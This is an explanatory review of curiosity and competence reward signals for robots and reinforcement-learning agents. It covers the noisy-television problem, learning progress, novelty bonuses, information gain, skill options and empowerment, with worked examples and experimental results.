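All the systems in the review have one model that predicts the consequences of the robot's actions and a second that predicts how wrong the first will be. The simplest systems choose the action with the largest expected error, on the reasoning that the robot has the most to learn where its predictions are worst. This works well if the robot can learn everything it encounters and any noise is equally strong everywhere.

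In a real room, some things stay unpredictable however long a robot studies them. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. Its error stays high, so it keeps hitting the wall, learns nothing and may damage itself. An earlier paper, *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004), uses the example of a television tuned to an empty channel. Nothing is harder to predict than the "snow" on the screen, so a robot that seeks error would watch it for hours.

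Researchers now call this the noisy television problem, and it has followed curiosity rewards into new kinds of agent. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which is about agents built on large language models, still lists it as a well-known difficulty of rewarding surprise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain it by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and no amount of data removes it. They write the agent's next observation as

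o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g is the part that depends on the new state s′ and the action a, and ε is noise. A good model can learn g but never ε. The trap therefore tightens as the agent learns, because its errors shrink everywhere except where the noise is.

The television may already be on, or the agent may switch it on with a remote control. The second case is harder to deal with because the noise then depends on the agent's actions.

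### Rewarding a fall in error

The systems in the second group reward improvement in prediction. The reward is the robot's average error in the recent past minus its expected average error in the near future. The robot gets no reward in the long run for watching television static, because its predictions of the static stay bad.

This fix creates a new problem for any robot that can do more than one thing. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts what its camera will show after each move, with errors on a scale from 0 to 100. Beside a faulty sign that flashes at random, its error averages 50 and will never fall. In an empty corridor it knows well, the error stays at 2. At a ramp, where a trolley rolls when the robot nudges it, the error was 40 on the first visit and has dropped by half a unit on each visit since, so after 40 visits it is about 20.

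A robot rewarded for prediction error goes to the sign and stays there. If it is rewarded for falling error instead, it leaves the sign for the corridor, where it has nothing left to learn, because going there cuts its error by 48 and going to the ramp cuts it by only 30. The drop of 48 is the difference in error between two unrelated activities, and the robot has not improved at either of them.

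In their 2004 paper, Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot in front of a television showing static that finds it very interesting to open and close its eyes. It can't predict the static but can predict darkness perfectly, so each time it closes its eyes, its error drops sharply, which looks like learning progress. Opening them again raises the error by the same amount, so the rewards would cancel out over many blinks. But these systems choose each action for the drop in error they expect next, and switching can easily produce a larger drop than learning does.

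The solution is to compare errors from similar situations. The robot should compare its present error at the ramp with its earlier errors there, whatever it did in between. Schmidhuber had already tried this on a simulated grid, where two situations counted as similar only if they were identical. He compared the error just before a single experience with the error just after it. But a robot with continuous sensors never meets exactly the same situation twice, and one experience is a small sample for judging progress. The robot also starts with no list of activities, so it has to divide a single stream of sensations and motor commands into activities such as "gripping things" and "calling to people" for itself.

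### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues call their solution Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot stores every experience as a list of numbers recording what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than a set number of them, 50 in the 2004 version, the program splits it in two.

To choose the split, the program tests cuts along each of the numbers that describe a situation, such as the speed of a wheel. For each possible cut, it calculates the variance of the outcomes on each side, weights each variance by the number of experiences there, and adds the two. It then makes the cut with the smallest total, so each new region tends to contain situations with similar consequences. Repeated splitting produces a tree, so the program can find the region for any situation with a few comparisons.

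Each region has its own predictor. The experiments used the simplest kind, a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar stored situation and predicts the same outcome. Each region also keeps a list of its predictor's past squared errors. When the program splits a region, both halves inherit the list, so the program can estimate progress in each half immediately.

Learning progress is the negative of the change in average error within a region:

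LP(t) = −[Ē(t) − Ē(t − 15)]

Here Ē(t) is the average of the latest 25 errors and Ē(t − 15) is the same average 15 errors earlier. The count t goes up only when the robot acts in that region, so time spent elsewhere doesn't affect either average.

At the ramp, the errors fall from 40 to 28 over the first 25 visits, with an average of 34. Over the latest 25, visits 16 to 40, they fall from 32.5 to 20.5, with an average of 26.5. Learning progress is therefore 34 − 26.5 = 7.5. In the corridor it is 2 − 2 = 0. Beside the sign, both averages are close to 50, so learning progress is near 0 and equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative. The robot goes to the ramp because learning progress is highest there.

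Averaging keeps random errors at the sign from hiding the robot's progress on the ramp. Suppose the errors at the sign scatter independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two successive errors would then have a standard deviation of about 14, which would hide the ramp's improvement of half a unit per visit. With the two overlapping averages, the standard deviation of learning progress at the sign is about 2.2, well below the ramp's learning progress of 7.5. But averaging also makes the score slower to respond. Once the robot can predict the trolley and its error has levelled off, the ramp's score takes 40 more visits to reach zero, because the old, higher errors must first drop out of the averages.

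To choose an action, the robot lists those available, or a sample of them if there are infinitely many. It finds the region each would fall in and picks the action whose region has the highest recent learning progress. On a fixed share of turns, it acts at random instead. Without these random actions, it could permanently abandon a region where early progress was slow, because it updates its measure of a region's progress only when it acts there.

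Oudeyer and colleagues made an important simplification by having their robot maximise only the learning progress it expects from its next action, not a return. They did this so that their results would reflect the reward signal and not the peculiarities of a learning algorithm. They acknowledge that a robot in the wider world would need to plan, because it may have to do something dull before it reaches a place where it can learn.

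### A robot, a toy and three kinds of sound

In the first experiment, a simulated two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy and could sense only its distance from the toy. Each action set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, and the robot tried to predict the resulting distance. One third of the pitch range made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Another third made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. The remaining third made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the wheel speeds in a learnable but fairly complicated way. The robot was not told about these three zones, or even that pitch was a different kind of thing from wheel speed.

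Oudeyer and colleagues followed the robot for 5,000 steps. For about the first 250, it made all sounds equally often. It then concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Once it could predict those well, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, and it began to vary its wheel speeds. It rarely made the sounds that sent the toy off at random. It made its first split by pitch, at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost exactly where one of the zones began.

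They also compared this robot with one that chose actions at random and one that chose the action with the largest expected error. Every 100 actions, they paused learning and tested each robot on separate situations in which the toy stood still. The random robot did best at first, because a third of its actions fell in that zone while the curious robot was still choosing the easy sounds. After about 3,000 actions in a typical run, the curious robot switched to that zone and its error fell quickly. Its error levelled off after around 5,000 actions, compared with 11,000 for the random robot. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned this part of its world about 2.6 times faster than the random one.

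The gain in speed is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. In the typical run, the final error was about 0.09 with curiosity and 0.096 with random choice, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The setting also suited the method, because the researchers had included exactly one thing worth learning at length.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the robot acted at random. It gives a typical share of 0.35 for the experiments when describing the algorithm, but 0.15 when describing this experiment. The second figure fits the results better, because the robot came to spend 85% of its time on the sounds that stopped the toy. If 35% of its actions had been random, with a third of those landing in the right zone, it could have spent at most about 77% of its time there. The 2004 paper gives a typical value of 0.2.

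### The playground experiment

For the second experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, crouch and bite, or strike with a leg, and five numbers set the direction, depth, strength and angle of these movements. Three binary sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its head. To learn what striking does, the robot had to strike the right toy while looking at it, which random actions almost never achieve.

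Each action took about a second, and the researchers made sure everything came to rest before the next. A run lasted most of a day. In one run that they describe in detail, the robot began with actions of all kinds, then for a time only moved its head. After that it spent a period biting in all directions, then another striking in all directions. Next it looked around the edges of one toy, as the toy went in and out of view. It bit the toy that could be bitten only after that, and finally it struck the one that would swing.

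To find out how typical this was, the researchers recorded several thousand actions by the real robot, fitted a statistical model of the play mat to them and ran the algorithm 200 times in the model. In 34% of runs, the robot followed the full sequence, looking first and then biting and striking, each with misdirected attempts before well-aimed ones. It reached a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable striking in 78%. Biting usually came before striking, but in some runs it came after.

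The robot received no reward specifically for biting or striking, so these figures are good evidence that learning progress can lead a robot to organised and increasingly difficult behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the signal alone produced the order, because the researchers' choice of movements already ordered the activities from simple to complex: turning the head takes two of the five numbers, biting takes three and striking takes four. All 200 runs also used the same model of one play mat, and the paper gives no figures for random choice or error-seeking in that setting.

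Oudeyer and colleagues use the term "progress niche" for a situation that currently offers high learning progress. A niche depends on the learner as much as on the environment, and it disappears as the learner exploits it. They suggest that a drive towards such niches might help explain why infants take up an activity at one age and drop it later, but they don't believe it could be the only drive behind a child's development. Later experiments tested whether people follow their own learning progress.

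### Predicting without being able

Learning progress, as this system calculates it, measures improvement in prediction, not competence. The robot bit the toy to improve its predictions of what would happen, and successful bites became frequent while they were still informative. Likewise, if the warehouse robot learned to predict that it would drop every glass it lifted, its learning progress with glasses would fall to zero and it would leave them alone without having become any better at carrying them.

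Surveys of the field make the same distinction. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* follows a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan that separates knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how well an agent can model its environment, from competence-based rewards. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a chapter that Oudeyer co-wrote, places the playground robot in the knowledge-based category and agents that set themselves goals and practise reaching them in the other.

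Like Gershman's formula, the signal does not depend on what the robot is learning about. Aubret and colleagues report a definition by Oudeyer and Kaplan under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean. This is an advantage for a robot on a play mat, because the designer doesn't have to list approved toys. But it is a serious gap in a signal meant to stand for what people value, because people care a good deal about which things a machine learns by experiment.

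### Later ways of measuring what is new

Later researchers have mostly worked with neural networks and camera images, and have devised many other signals of the same family. These are among the most common:

| Signal | Reward | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based novelty | 1/√N | the agent has rarely seen this observation |
| Random network distillation | ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖² | the observation is unlike those in training |
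| Error in learned features | ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖² | the relevant part of the outcome is surprising |
| Disagreement | Var[fᵢ(s, a)] | several models predict different outcomes |
| Information gain | KL(p(θ∣D) ‖ p(θ)) | the data D change the agent's beliefs |

In count-based novelty, the reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met an observation. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a plain count would stay at 1. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a pseudo-count inferred from a model that assigns probabilities to observations. If the model gives an observation probability p, and p′ after one more sighting, the pseudo-count is p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). Another sighting of a familiar observation barely changes its probability, so the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large.

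*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a model simple enough to check by hand. The model estimates the probability of each of four possible observations by adding one to its count and dividing by the total of the adjusted counts. After eight observations, three of them red, the probability of red is 4/12, and another red would raise it to 5/13. The pseudo-count is then 4, one more than the true count, and the reward is 1/2.

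Random network distillation uses a network f, with fixed random weights, to turn each observation s into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the list, and its error is the reward. The error shrinks as f̂ trains on similar observations, so it works as a rough measure of how often the agent has seen them. Each observation has one fixed correct answer, which removes one source of noise. But a screen of random pixels is a new observation every time, so the agent can keep earning reward by watching it.

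Another approach is to predict features, φ, instead of whole images. The agent learns the features by inferring which action took it from one observation to the next, so they keep mainly what its actions can affect. They should leave out static on a television across the room, but they will include it if the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) lists this weakness and also notes that these methods struggle when the agent must remember a long history to know where it is. The paper describes robust learned features as an open problem.

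The disagreement method uses the variance among several models' predictions as the reward. The agent trains all the models on the same experience, and their predictions differ where data are scarce. On pure noise, the models should all come to predict the same average image, so the reward should fade, but training several models takes more computation than training one.

Information gain comes closest to a direct measure of learning. The agent holds a probability distribution p(θ) over possible models θ of its world and updates it to p(θ∣D) when data D arrive. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the robot thinks a trolley is equally likely to be loaded or empty, and a nudge makes it 90% sure that the trolley is loaded, the gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. An hour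 of television snow doesn't change the robot's beliefs, so it earns no reward. However, no one can maintain an exact distribution over all the settings of a large neural network, and Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations are slow and hard to apply to images. Schmidhuber later extended learning progress to include progress in compressing everything the agent has observed.

### Handling noise in 2025 and 2026

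Hou and colleagues adapt learning progress to neural networks. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict the size of the error that the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is this expected old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 40 to 20 earns the same reward as a fall from 4 to 2. The second network replaces the averages used in the 2007 system. A single old error could be high or low by luck, and they prove that a reward based on one can be negative even when the agent has learned something. A reward based on the expected error is zero only when the information gain is zero, under simplifying assumptions about the noise.

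They tested the method in a simulated maze with 2,176 positions the agent could visit. In one version, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, choosing to stand still replaced the camera image with a random photograph. The method covered an average of 1,348 positions across the noisy and noise-free versions, about 95 more than the next-best method. In the noise-free maze alone, another method did slightly better.

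A second test shows more clearly the trade-off between resisting noise and exploring widely without it. The agent drives a car in a hilly landscape, and exploration is measured as the share of combinations of position and speed that it tries. Without noise, learning progress covered 76.5%, compared with 91.2% for disagreement and 90.9% for error in learned features. The researchers then added an action that replaced the agent's readings with random numbers. Coverage fell to 67.0% for learning progress, 61.0% for disagreement and 12.8% for error in learned features. Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was smaller than the variation among the five runs.

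Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, propose a reward for the part of the error that training can still remove. They begin with the total improvement of the model over everything the agent has visited. Added up over a whole run, most terms cancel, and each visit contributes its error at the time minus the error that will remain when training ends. The agent doesn't know the final error in advance, so a second network learns to estimate it. The reward is then

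current error − estimated final error

If the estimate is always zero, the reward is just the prediction error. If the estimate is the error just after one update on the same experience, the reward is Schmidhuber's one-step learning progress. Learning to estimate how hard something is to predict is much easier than learning to predict it. In the experiment, the estimate for the noisy part of the world was within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

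The world was a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each with its own pattern of 200 black or white pixels. On one half the patterns were fixed. On the other half they changed at random on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the fixed half at the end of training, where lower is better:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
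| Count-based novelty | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, using the pixels | 6.84 |
| Error above the estimated final error | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error went to the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. The two rows for random network distillation differ only in the network's input, so the results depend heavily on whether noise can reach the signal. One-step learning progress ended worse than random movement, which supports Oudeyer and colleagues' decision to average over many errors. Random movement was unusually hard to beat here because the grid had no walls, so a wandering agent soon reached the half it could learn. Bhaskara and Wang made the grid simple on purpose and have not yet tested their reward on anything more complex.

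Noise matters less in some environments than these experiments might suggest. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent and measures how useful the resulting world models are for later tasks. It sorts the rewards into curiosity, which depends on prediction; entropy, which depends on the spread of states visited; and competency, which depends on the link between choices and outcomes. Curiosity did best overall. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, plain prediction error was one of the strongest rewards, and the best reward reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself. Rewarding prediction error evidently works well where most surprises are learnable, but the agent can get stuck if it finds a lasting source of noise.

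Better training doesn't remove this trap. Viteri and colleagues set aside the difficulty of learning and ask what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, under rules the agent already knows, and never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

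An agent that inspects gives up only a stream of random digits, which has no value because the agent could generate one itself. If it plays instead, it can wait as long as it likes and still not know whether silence means "never" or "not yet". Even so, every policy that maximises the reward for surprise skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor, and so does every policy that maximises the count-based bonus over 64 or more observations.

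Only some forms of information gain do better. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted total information gain always favours the policy from which the agent learns more, provided the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and rules none out at the start. Other rewards based on changes of belief can fail because the total may depend on how the evidence is divided into steps. An agent may then earn more reward by taking in less evidence in stages than by learning everything at once.

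## Competence as skill and as control over the surroundings

An agent that maximises information gain learns all it can about its world, but it may still be unable to do anything useful there. Barto thinks a theory based on prediction alone is wrong about the purpose of intrinsic motivation. In his view, animals and people explore to become able to do things, and knowledge is one means to that end. Researchers have based reward signals on this ability, called competence, in two ways. Some reward an agent for acquiring or improving skills. Others reward it for empowerment, which is high wherever the agent's actions could make a large difference, whether or not it takes them.

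### White's effectance

In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) rejected the idea that exploration was another drive to add to Hull's list. If exploration were a drive, as Barto points out, boredom would have to be its reward. White instead proposed "effectance motivation", a general need to deal with the environment that occupies an animal's spare waking time between urgent bodily needs. An animal that acts on this motivation learns what it can make happen and how, and so builds skills that serve many later purposes.

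Earlier writers had come close to this idea. In a 1901 book on play, Karl Groos wrote that people want to know about effects and to be the ones who produce them. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) identify as a forerunner the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause".

The word "competence" covers several different things. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) use four that Deterding and colleagues drew from decades of psychological writing. A child who bangs a piano key and hears a note experiences effectance, the feeling of causing something. A pianist who plays a tune she knows is using a skill. If she plays a difficult piece well, she also experiences performing a task, and if she can play more this year than last, her capacity has grown. Lintunen and colleagues match each of the four to existing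 machine learning reward functions, and these functions reward quite different behaviour from one another.

For effectance, they suggest a reward that Raileanu and Rocktäschel proposed in 2020:

reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here φ again stands for learned features of what the agent can affect. The numerator is the size of the change in these features from one observation to the next, and N(s′) is how many times the agent has been in the resulting state. If the warehouse robot topples a shelf and the features change by 6, its reward is 6 the first time it reaches that state and 2 the ninth time. This decline fits White's original idea that an effect had to be novel to satisfy effectance, a condition that recent psychologists have dropped.

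### Control or prediction

Barto contrasts his view with Schmidhuber's. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that data interest an observer for as long as the observer is learning to compress them. Compressing data means finding a regularity that allows a shorter description. He thinks the same drive to improve compression motivates infants when they explore, as well as mathematicians, composers and comedians. On this view, people learn to control things because acting on the world produces data that improve their model of it.

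Barto is convinced that control mattered more than prediction in the evolution of cognition, because a prediction is useful only if it changes what an animal does. People can't control the weather, for example, but a forecast lets them cancel a picnic or carry an umbrella. An agent that learns for the sake of control also needs much less knowledge, because it can use small models of the regularities that matter to particular skills instead of a model of the whole world. Barto grants that Schmidhuber would argue the reverse, and he leaves the dispute to future research.

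The two views conflict less once we separate why a motive evolved from what satisfies it. Evolution may have favoured curious animals because prediction helped them control things, even if the animals find prediction itself rewarding. But the views still imply different things about what people find rewarding now. A juggler who can keep three balls in the air may correctly predict every time that she will drop the fourth, yet keep practising, which is easier to explain if she wants control. Schmidhuber could answer that she still has to learn exactly how each throw will go wrong. People who travel across the world to watch an eclipse are harder for Barto to explain, since they can't affect it and hardly need to prepare for it. Both motives probably exist, in which case a reward for competence would leave out part of curiosity.

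### Skills as options

In 2004, Barto's group put White's idea of reusable skills into a program. Singh and colleagues represented each skill as an option, which is something like a subroutine. An option consists of a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it and a condition for ending it. For example, a warehouse robot might have an option for fetching a trolley. The robot can start the option wherever it knows the way to the trolley, the policy steers it round obstacles, and the option ends when its gripper closes on the handle. Because the policy responds to what happens on the way, an option is more flexible than a fixed list of moves. One option can also call another, so an agent can build complicated skills out of simple ones.

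The agent also learns a model of each option, which gives the probability that the option will end in each state and the expected reward along the way. It can then plan with whole skills, as a person plans to drive to the station without thinking about the pedals.

Designers usually supply the options themselves. Singh and colleagues instead had the agent create them, with the help of a built-in list of "salient" events, which in their experiment were changes in light and sound. The first time such an event happens, the program sets up a new option for bringing it about. The agent then earns an intrinsic reward whenever the event occurs:

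intrinsic reward = k × (1 − P)

P is the probability that the option's model assigned to the outcome, and k is a constant. If the model assigned a probability of 0.1, the reward is 0.9k. Once the model has improved and assigns 0.95, the reward is only 0.05k. This reward affects which events the agent tries to bring about, but the program does not use it to train the options' policies.

The agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that controlled music. It had an eye, a hand and a marker that it could move around, and it could use an object only when both eye and hand were on it. Pressing the blue block started the music and pressing the red one stopped it, but the agent could tell their colours apart only with the light on. Kicking the ball sent it towards the marker, and the bell rang if the ball hit it. The monkey cried out only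 if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing. Starting from scratch, the agent needed 14 steps to make the monkey cry out. It had to turn on the light to find the blue block, start the music, turn the light off, put the marker on the bell and kick the ball.

At first the agent acted at random. After it had encountered a salient event a few times, it tried to repeat it, which improved both the skill and the prediction. The reward then faded and the agent moved on. It learned to control the light early and the monkey last. It kept switching the light on and off long after doing so had stopped being rewarding, because the harder skills required it. It learned those harder skills fairly quickly once it had the simpler ones.

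Singh and colleagues also gave two agents an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out, and gave one of them the intrinsic reward as well. The agent with both rewards needed far fewer steps between cries, averaged over 100 repetitions. This is good evidence that practising easy skills can make a long task learnable. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would acquire skills in an ordinary room, because the researchers chose the salient events and designed the objects so that the hard effects were made up of easy ones. They acknowledged that unexpected salient events could not explain what makes many kinds of exploration interesting.

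### Progress on self-set goals

Although the playroom agent acquires skills, its reward depends on how badly it predicts. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, which builds on their typology of 2007, accordingly place a companion paper on the same approach among the knowledge-based rewards. (Besides knowledge-based and competence-based rewards, their typology has a class of "morphological" ones, which depend on relations among signals that arrive together, such as a sound that keeps time with a movement.)

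A competence-based agent makes decisions on two levels. On the upper level, it picks a goal, which is some pattern in what it senses and does. On the lower level, it tries to reach the goal until it succeeds or runs out of time. Its incompetence at the goal is the distance between the goal pattern and the one it achieved.

A designer could reward incompetence itself, so that the agent always chose its hardest goals. Such an agent would have the same trouble as one that seeks prediction error, because impossible goals stay hard for ever. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer competence progress:

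reward = average miss in earlier attempts − average miss in recent attempts

Suppose the warehouse robot sets itself the goal of pushing a trolley onto a mark on the floor. It misses by an average of 60 cm in its first ten attempts and 35 cm in its next ten, so its competence progress is 25. When its average miss has settled at 5 cm, progress is 0. A robot that tries to push the trolley through a wall also has a progress of 0, because it always misses by the same distance. The most rewarding goals are those the robot is bad at but improving at quickly. Oudeyer and Kaplan offer this as a model of "flow", Csikszentmihalyi's term for the pleasure of a well-matched challenge. With this reward, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how difficult the goals should be.

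A robot that already predicts it will drop every glass earns no reward for learning progress, because its predictions aren't improving. A reward for competence progress gives it a reason to practise, but only once it starts to drop fewer.

Oudeyer and Kaplan knew of very few systems of this kind when they wrote, but Lintunen and colleagues describe some later ones. In one, the agent imagines its goals by drawing them from a compressed representation of what it has seen, and it gets more reward the closer it comes to the imagined scene. Another, called CURIOUS, chooses the kinds of goals at which its success rate is changing, so it practises skills it is improving and returns to those it is losing.

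Competence progress rewards an agent for improving. A surgeon who has mastered an operation and performs it perfectly every week would receive no reward, although most people would call her more competent than a student who is improving fast. Like learning progress, the reward also does not depend on what the agent is getting better at, so a robot that improves at throwing glasses against a wall receives as much as one that improves at carrying them.

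### Empowerment as channel capacity

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. They observe that most people say yes, even if they have no bottle to open. People also prefer health to sickness and freedom to imprisonment. Salge and colleagues think the common element is preparedness, because it is better, other things being equal, to keep one's options open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a measure of this in 2005, which they called empowerment.

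The measure treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by choosing actions and reads it with its own sensors some steps later. If different actions reliably produce different readings, a lot of information gets through. The empowerment of the agent's present state is the most that could get through, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

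𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(Sₜ₊ₙ ; Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

The A's are the agent's next n actions, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what it senses after the last of them. I is the mutual information between them, which is the uncertainty about the later sensation minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions:

I(S ; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ k bits when k outcomes are equally likely. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over the possible sequences of actions. In the usual version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not observe its surroundings again until the sequence ends.

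If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. Suppose the warehouse robot can move one bay north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and senses only its position. On open floor, its five actions lead to five different bays. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it has only three different outcomes. In a sealed cell, every action has the same outcome.

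| Robot's position | Outcomes after one step | Empowerment | Outcomes after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment moves out of a corner onto the open floor, and it will do almost anything to avoid sealed cells. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, because a dead agent can no longer affect anything it senses.

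Randomness lowers empowerment even when it makes more outcomes possible. Suppose a patch of floor is so slippery that every action sends the robot to one of five bays at random. Knowing the action does not help predict the bay, so H(S) and H(S | A) are both log₂ 5, and empowerment is 0, as in the sealed cell. If the floor is drier, so that the action works half the time and the robot slides at random the other half, each action leads to the intended bay with probability 0.6 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. Empowerment is then about 0.55 bits. A robot that seeks prediction error would be drawn to the slippery patch, while one that seeks empowerment would avoid it.

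Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do from its current state, not on what it has done or will do next. To achieve the maximum in the formula, the robot on open floor would have to pick each of its five actions equally often, but it has 2.3 bits of empowerment even if it never moves. Novelty and learning progress, by contrast, both fade as the agent gains experience. Oudeyer and Kaplan list empowerment among the knowledge-based rewards because it doesn't involve the agent setting goals or measure how well the agent reaches them.

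### Computing it

The count takes more computation as the agent looks further ahead. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps and nearly ten million of ten steps, although on open floor the ten-step sequences lead to only 221 different bays. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, reduce the computation by trying a random sample of sequences and counting the different outcomes. This works well if the outcomes are about equally easy to reach. With ten equally likely outcomes, 50 samples find nearly all of them by their formula. If one outcome has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 100 samples find fewer than seven. A sampled estimate is therefore most likely to miss outcomes that take an exact series of actions, like the monkey's cry in the playroom.

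When outcomes involve chance, counting is not enough, and the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a distribution over actions and repeatedly adjusts it to let more information through the channel. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while running. For continuous movements, researchers often approximate the world as a simple linear channel with added noise, whose capacity engineers already know how to find.

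Another approach has the agent learn a set of skills with distinguishable results, which brings empowerment back to the options of the playroom. In Variational Intrinsic Control, which Lintunen and colleagues describe, the agent picks a skill g in a starting state s₀ and follows it to a final state sₜ. A second model then guesses from the two states which skill it was. The reward is

log q(g | s₀, sₜ) − log p(g | s₀)

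where q is the probability that the guessing model gives to the right skill and p is the probability with which the agent had picked it. Take four skills that the agent picks equally often. If each ends somewhere different, the guess is always right and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, which is also the empowerment of an agent with four distinguishable outcomes. If two of the skills end in the same place, the model can only give each of them a probability of ½, and the reward for those two drops to 1 bit. The agent thus has a reason to make its skills different from one another. A related method, Diversity Is All You Need, judges the skill from the current state alone, and has produced simulated bodies that run, hop and flip although nobody rewarded those movements.

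The designer's choices still affect what empowerment rewards, and the most important is which sensor readings count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer chooses which parts of the future state the agent is meant to control. If the warehouse robot's measure covers only its own position, the robot gains no empowerment from being able to move parcels, but if the measure also covers the position of every parcel, a crowded storeroom may give the robot more empowerment than open floor. Salge and colleagues call the measure universal because the mathematics is the same for any sensor. Their examples of what it could cover include money in a bank account, rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. When the measure covers rank, gaining empowerment can also mean gaining power over others.

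The agent also needs a model of what its actions do, and the formula does not reward improving that model. Salge and colleagues point out that outcomes can look random in a place the agent has hardly visited. The agent then stays away, although it might have learned to control a great deal there. Empowerment ranks places once the agent knows its surroundings, so the researchers regard it as a complement to curiosity.

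### Curiosity and empowerment in the same world

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in the same agents. Their main world was a grid with walls, lava and ice. Lava killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice made it slip at random. The agent started in a corner room with a narrow exit between walls and lava. It could reach the larger area beyond the exit by a short route over the ice or a longer one on firm ground. It could go forward, turn left or turn right.

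The researchers used two agents. The tabular agent received its exact position and direction and counted what followed each action. The other agent, based on DreamerV3, received only images of its immediate surroundings and had to learn its own internal description of them, so what counted as a state changed as it learned.

Over 10,000 steps and five repetitions, the tabular agent discovered most of the world when it sought information gain, but it often died because it kept going back to the ice to learn exactly how it slipped, and slid into the lava. When it sought empowerment, it never died, but it never left its starting state. When the researchers added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there, and made more discoveries per death.

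The agent failed to leave its starting state in large part because the researchers measured empowerment only one step ahead. On any firm square, the agent's three actions lead to three different states, even when it faces a wall, because standing still leaves it in a different state from turning. Every firm square whose outcomes it has learned therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the agent gains nothing by going elsewhere. Squares it has not tried score lower because its model at first treats all outcomes there as equally likely. Measuring empowerment ten steps ahead would at least have distinguished a cramped room from an open one. The experiment is better evidence for the warning about unexplored places than for the idea that any agent seeking empowerment would stay where it started.

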